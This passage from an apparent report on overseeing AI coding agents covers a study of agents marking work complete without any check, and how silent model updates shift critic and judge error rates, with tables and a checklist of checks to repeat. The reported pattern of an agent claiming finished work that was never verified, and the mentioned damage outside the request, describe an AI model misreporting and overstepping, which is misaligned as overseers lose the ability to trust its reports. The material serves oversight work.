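The study is small and its participants mostly delegated short tasks, but the shortcuts it describes closely match the limits in the shop example. Neither a plan to correct one function nor the passing tests would show any sign of the damage to the bonus program.

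Khan and Kumar K S measured how often an agent's claim to have finished was supported by a check. Their sessions, all from the first author's work at Intel between April and October 2026, contained 893 exchanges in which the agent edited code. They looked for any check after the last edit, including running tests, running the changed program or opening a web page. About 23% of the exchanges had no such check (95% interval 17% to 36%). Of 322 items that an agent marked complete on its to-do list after editing, 58% had no check between the edit and the claim.

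The software recorded that a check had run but not whether it passed, so the share of claims with real support was probably lower. It also could not detect tests that the developer ran by hand. The estimate depends on the rules for recognizing checks, and an early version of those rules, which missed many informal checks, put the share of unchecked exchanges at 42%. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests, so a developer who relied on test results would often have had none to read.

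These figures come from one person using one product, so other teams' results may differ. A judge should treat "tests pass" as a claim and ask for the command, its output and the version of the code it ran on. A critic can quickly compare these and point out any file the agent edited after the last test.

### When a provider updates the model

A developer may replace the proposer, critic or judge without deciding to. Many models run on their providers' computers, and the provider can change the version behind a model's name. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had not chosen the model, because another team had set up the agent. Song recorded which reviewer models he had requested but could not confirm which versions had run. Khan and Kumar K S warn that upgrades silently change how agents behave, although they did not measure this.

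Known version changes show how large the effect can be. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the share of bugs found rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, five months later. Newer reviewers can also make different mistakes without being more accurate overall. The next table uses results from Cuadron and Gupta. Its last column applies them to a hypothetical 100 pieces of work, 80 of them correct.

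| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 56 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 78 |

Replacing GPT-5.6 with GPT-6.1 as the critic would let fewer mistakes through but reject good work much more often. If the agent had to attempt a repair after each rejection, the update could cancel much of the benefit of having a critic. Opus 5.5 would give slightly fewer correct verdicts than Opus 4.8 but catch more than four times as many mistakes, and many developers would prefer that. Neither tradeoff would be visible from a single accuracy figure.

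The checks that a developer needs to repeat depend on which model changed:

| Updated model | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Agent | Its error rate on a fixed set of tasks, including damage outside the request; whether it still obeys limits on actions that cannot be undone; whether the critic still finds its mistakes |
| Critic | The share of known bugs it finds and the share of correct work it rejects, using work by the current agent |
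| Judge | Its verdicts on stored disputes with known answers; if it supplies training rewards, whether higher rewards still go with more correct work |
| Model that writes tests | Whether its tests pass on code known to be correct and fail on code known to be faulty |

The critic belongs in the first row because how well it reviews a program depends on which model wrote it, as GPT-5.5's opposite effects on the two models' programs show. If one model fills every role, an update changes them all at once. Running the new critic on the old agent's stored work, and then on the new agent's, would separate the effect of changing the critic from the effect of changing the agent. Tests that people wrote and confirmed remain usable after any of these updates, though they cover only what those people thought to test.

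A small set of stored cases will reveal only large changes. If a critic finds 72 of 100 known bugs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so a real five-point drop could easily go unnoticed. Rare but serious mistakes, such as deleting the wrong records, need separate tests because a random sample may contain none.
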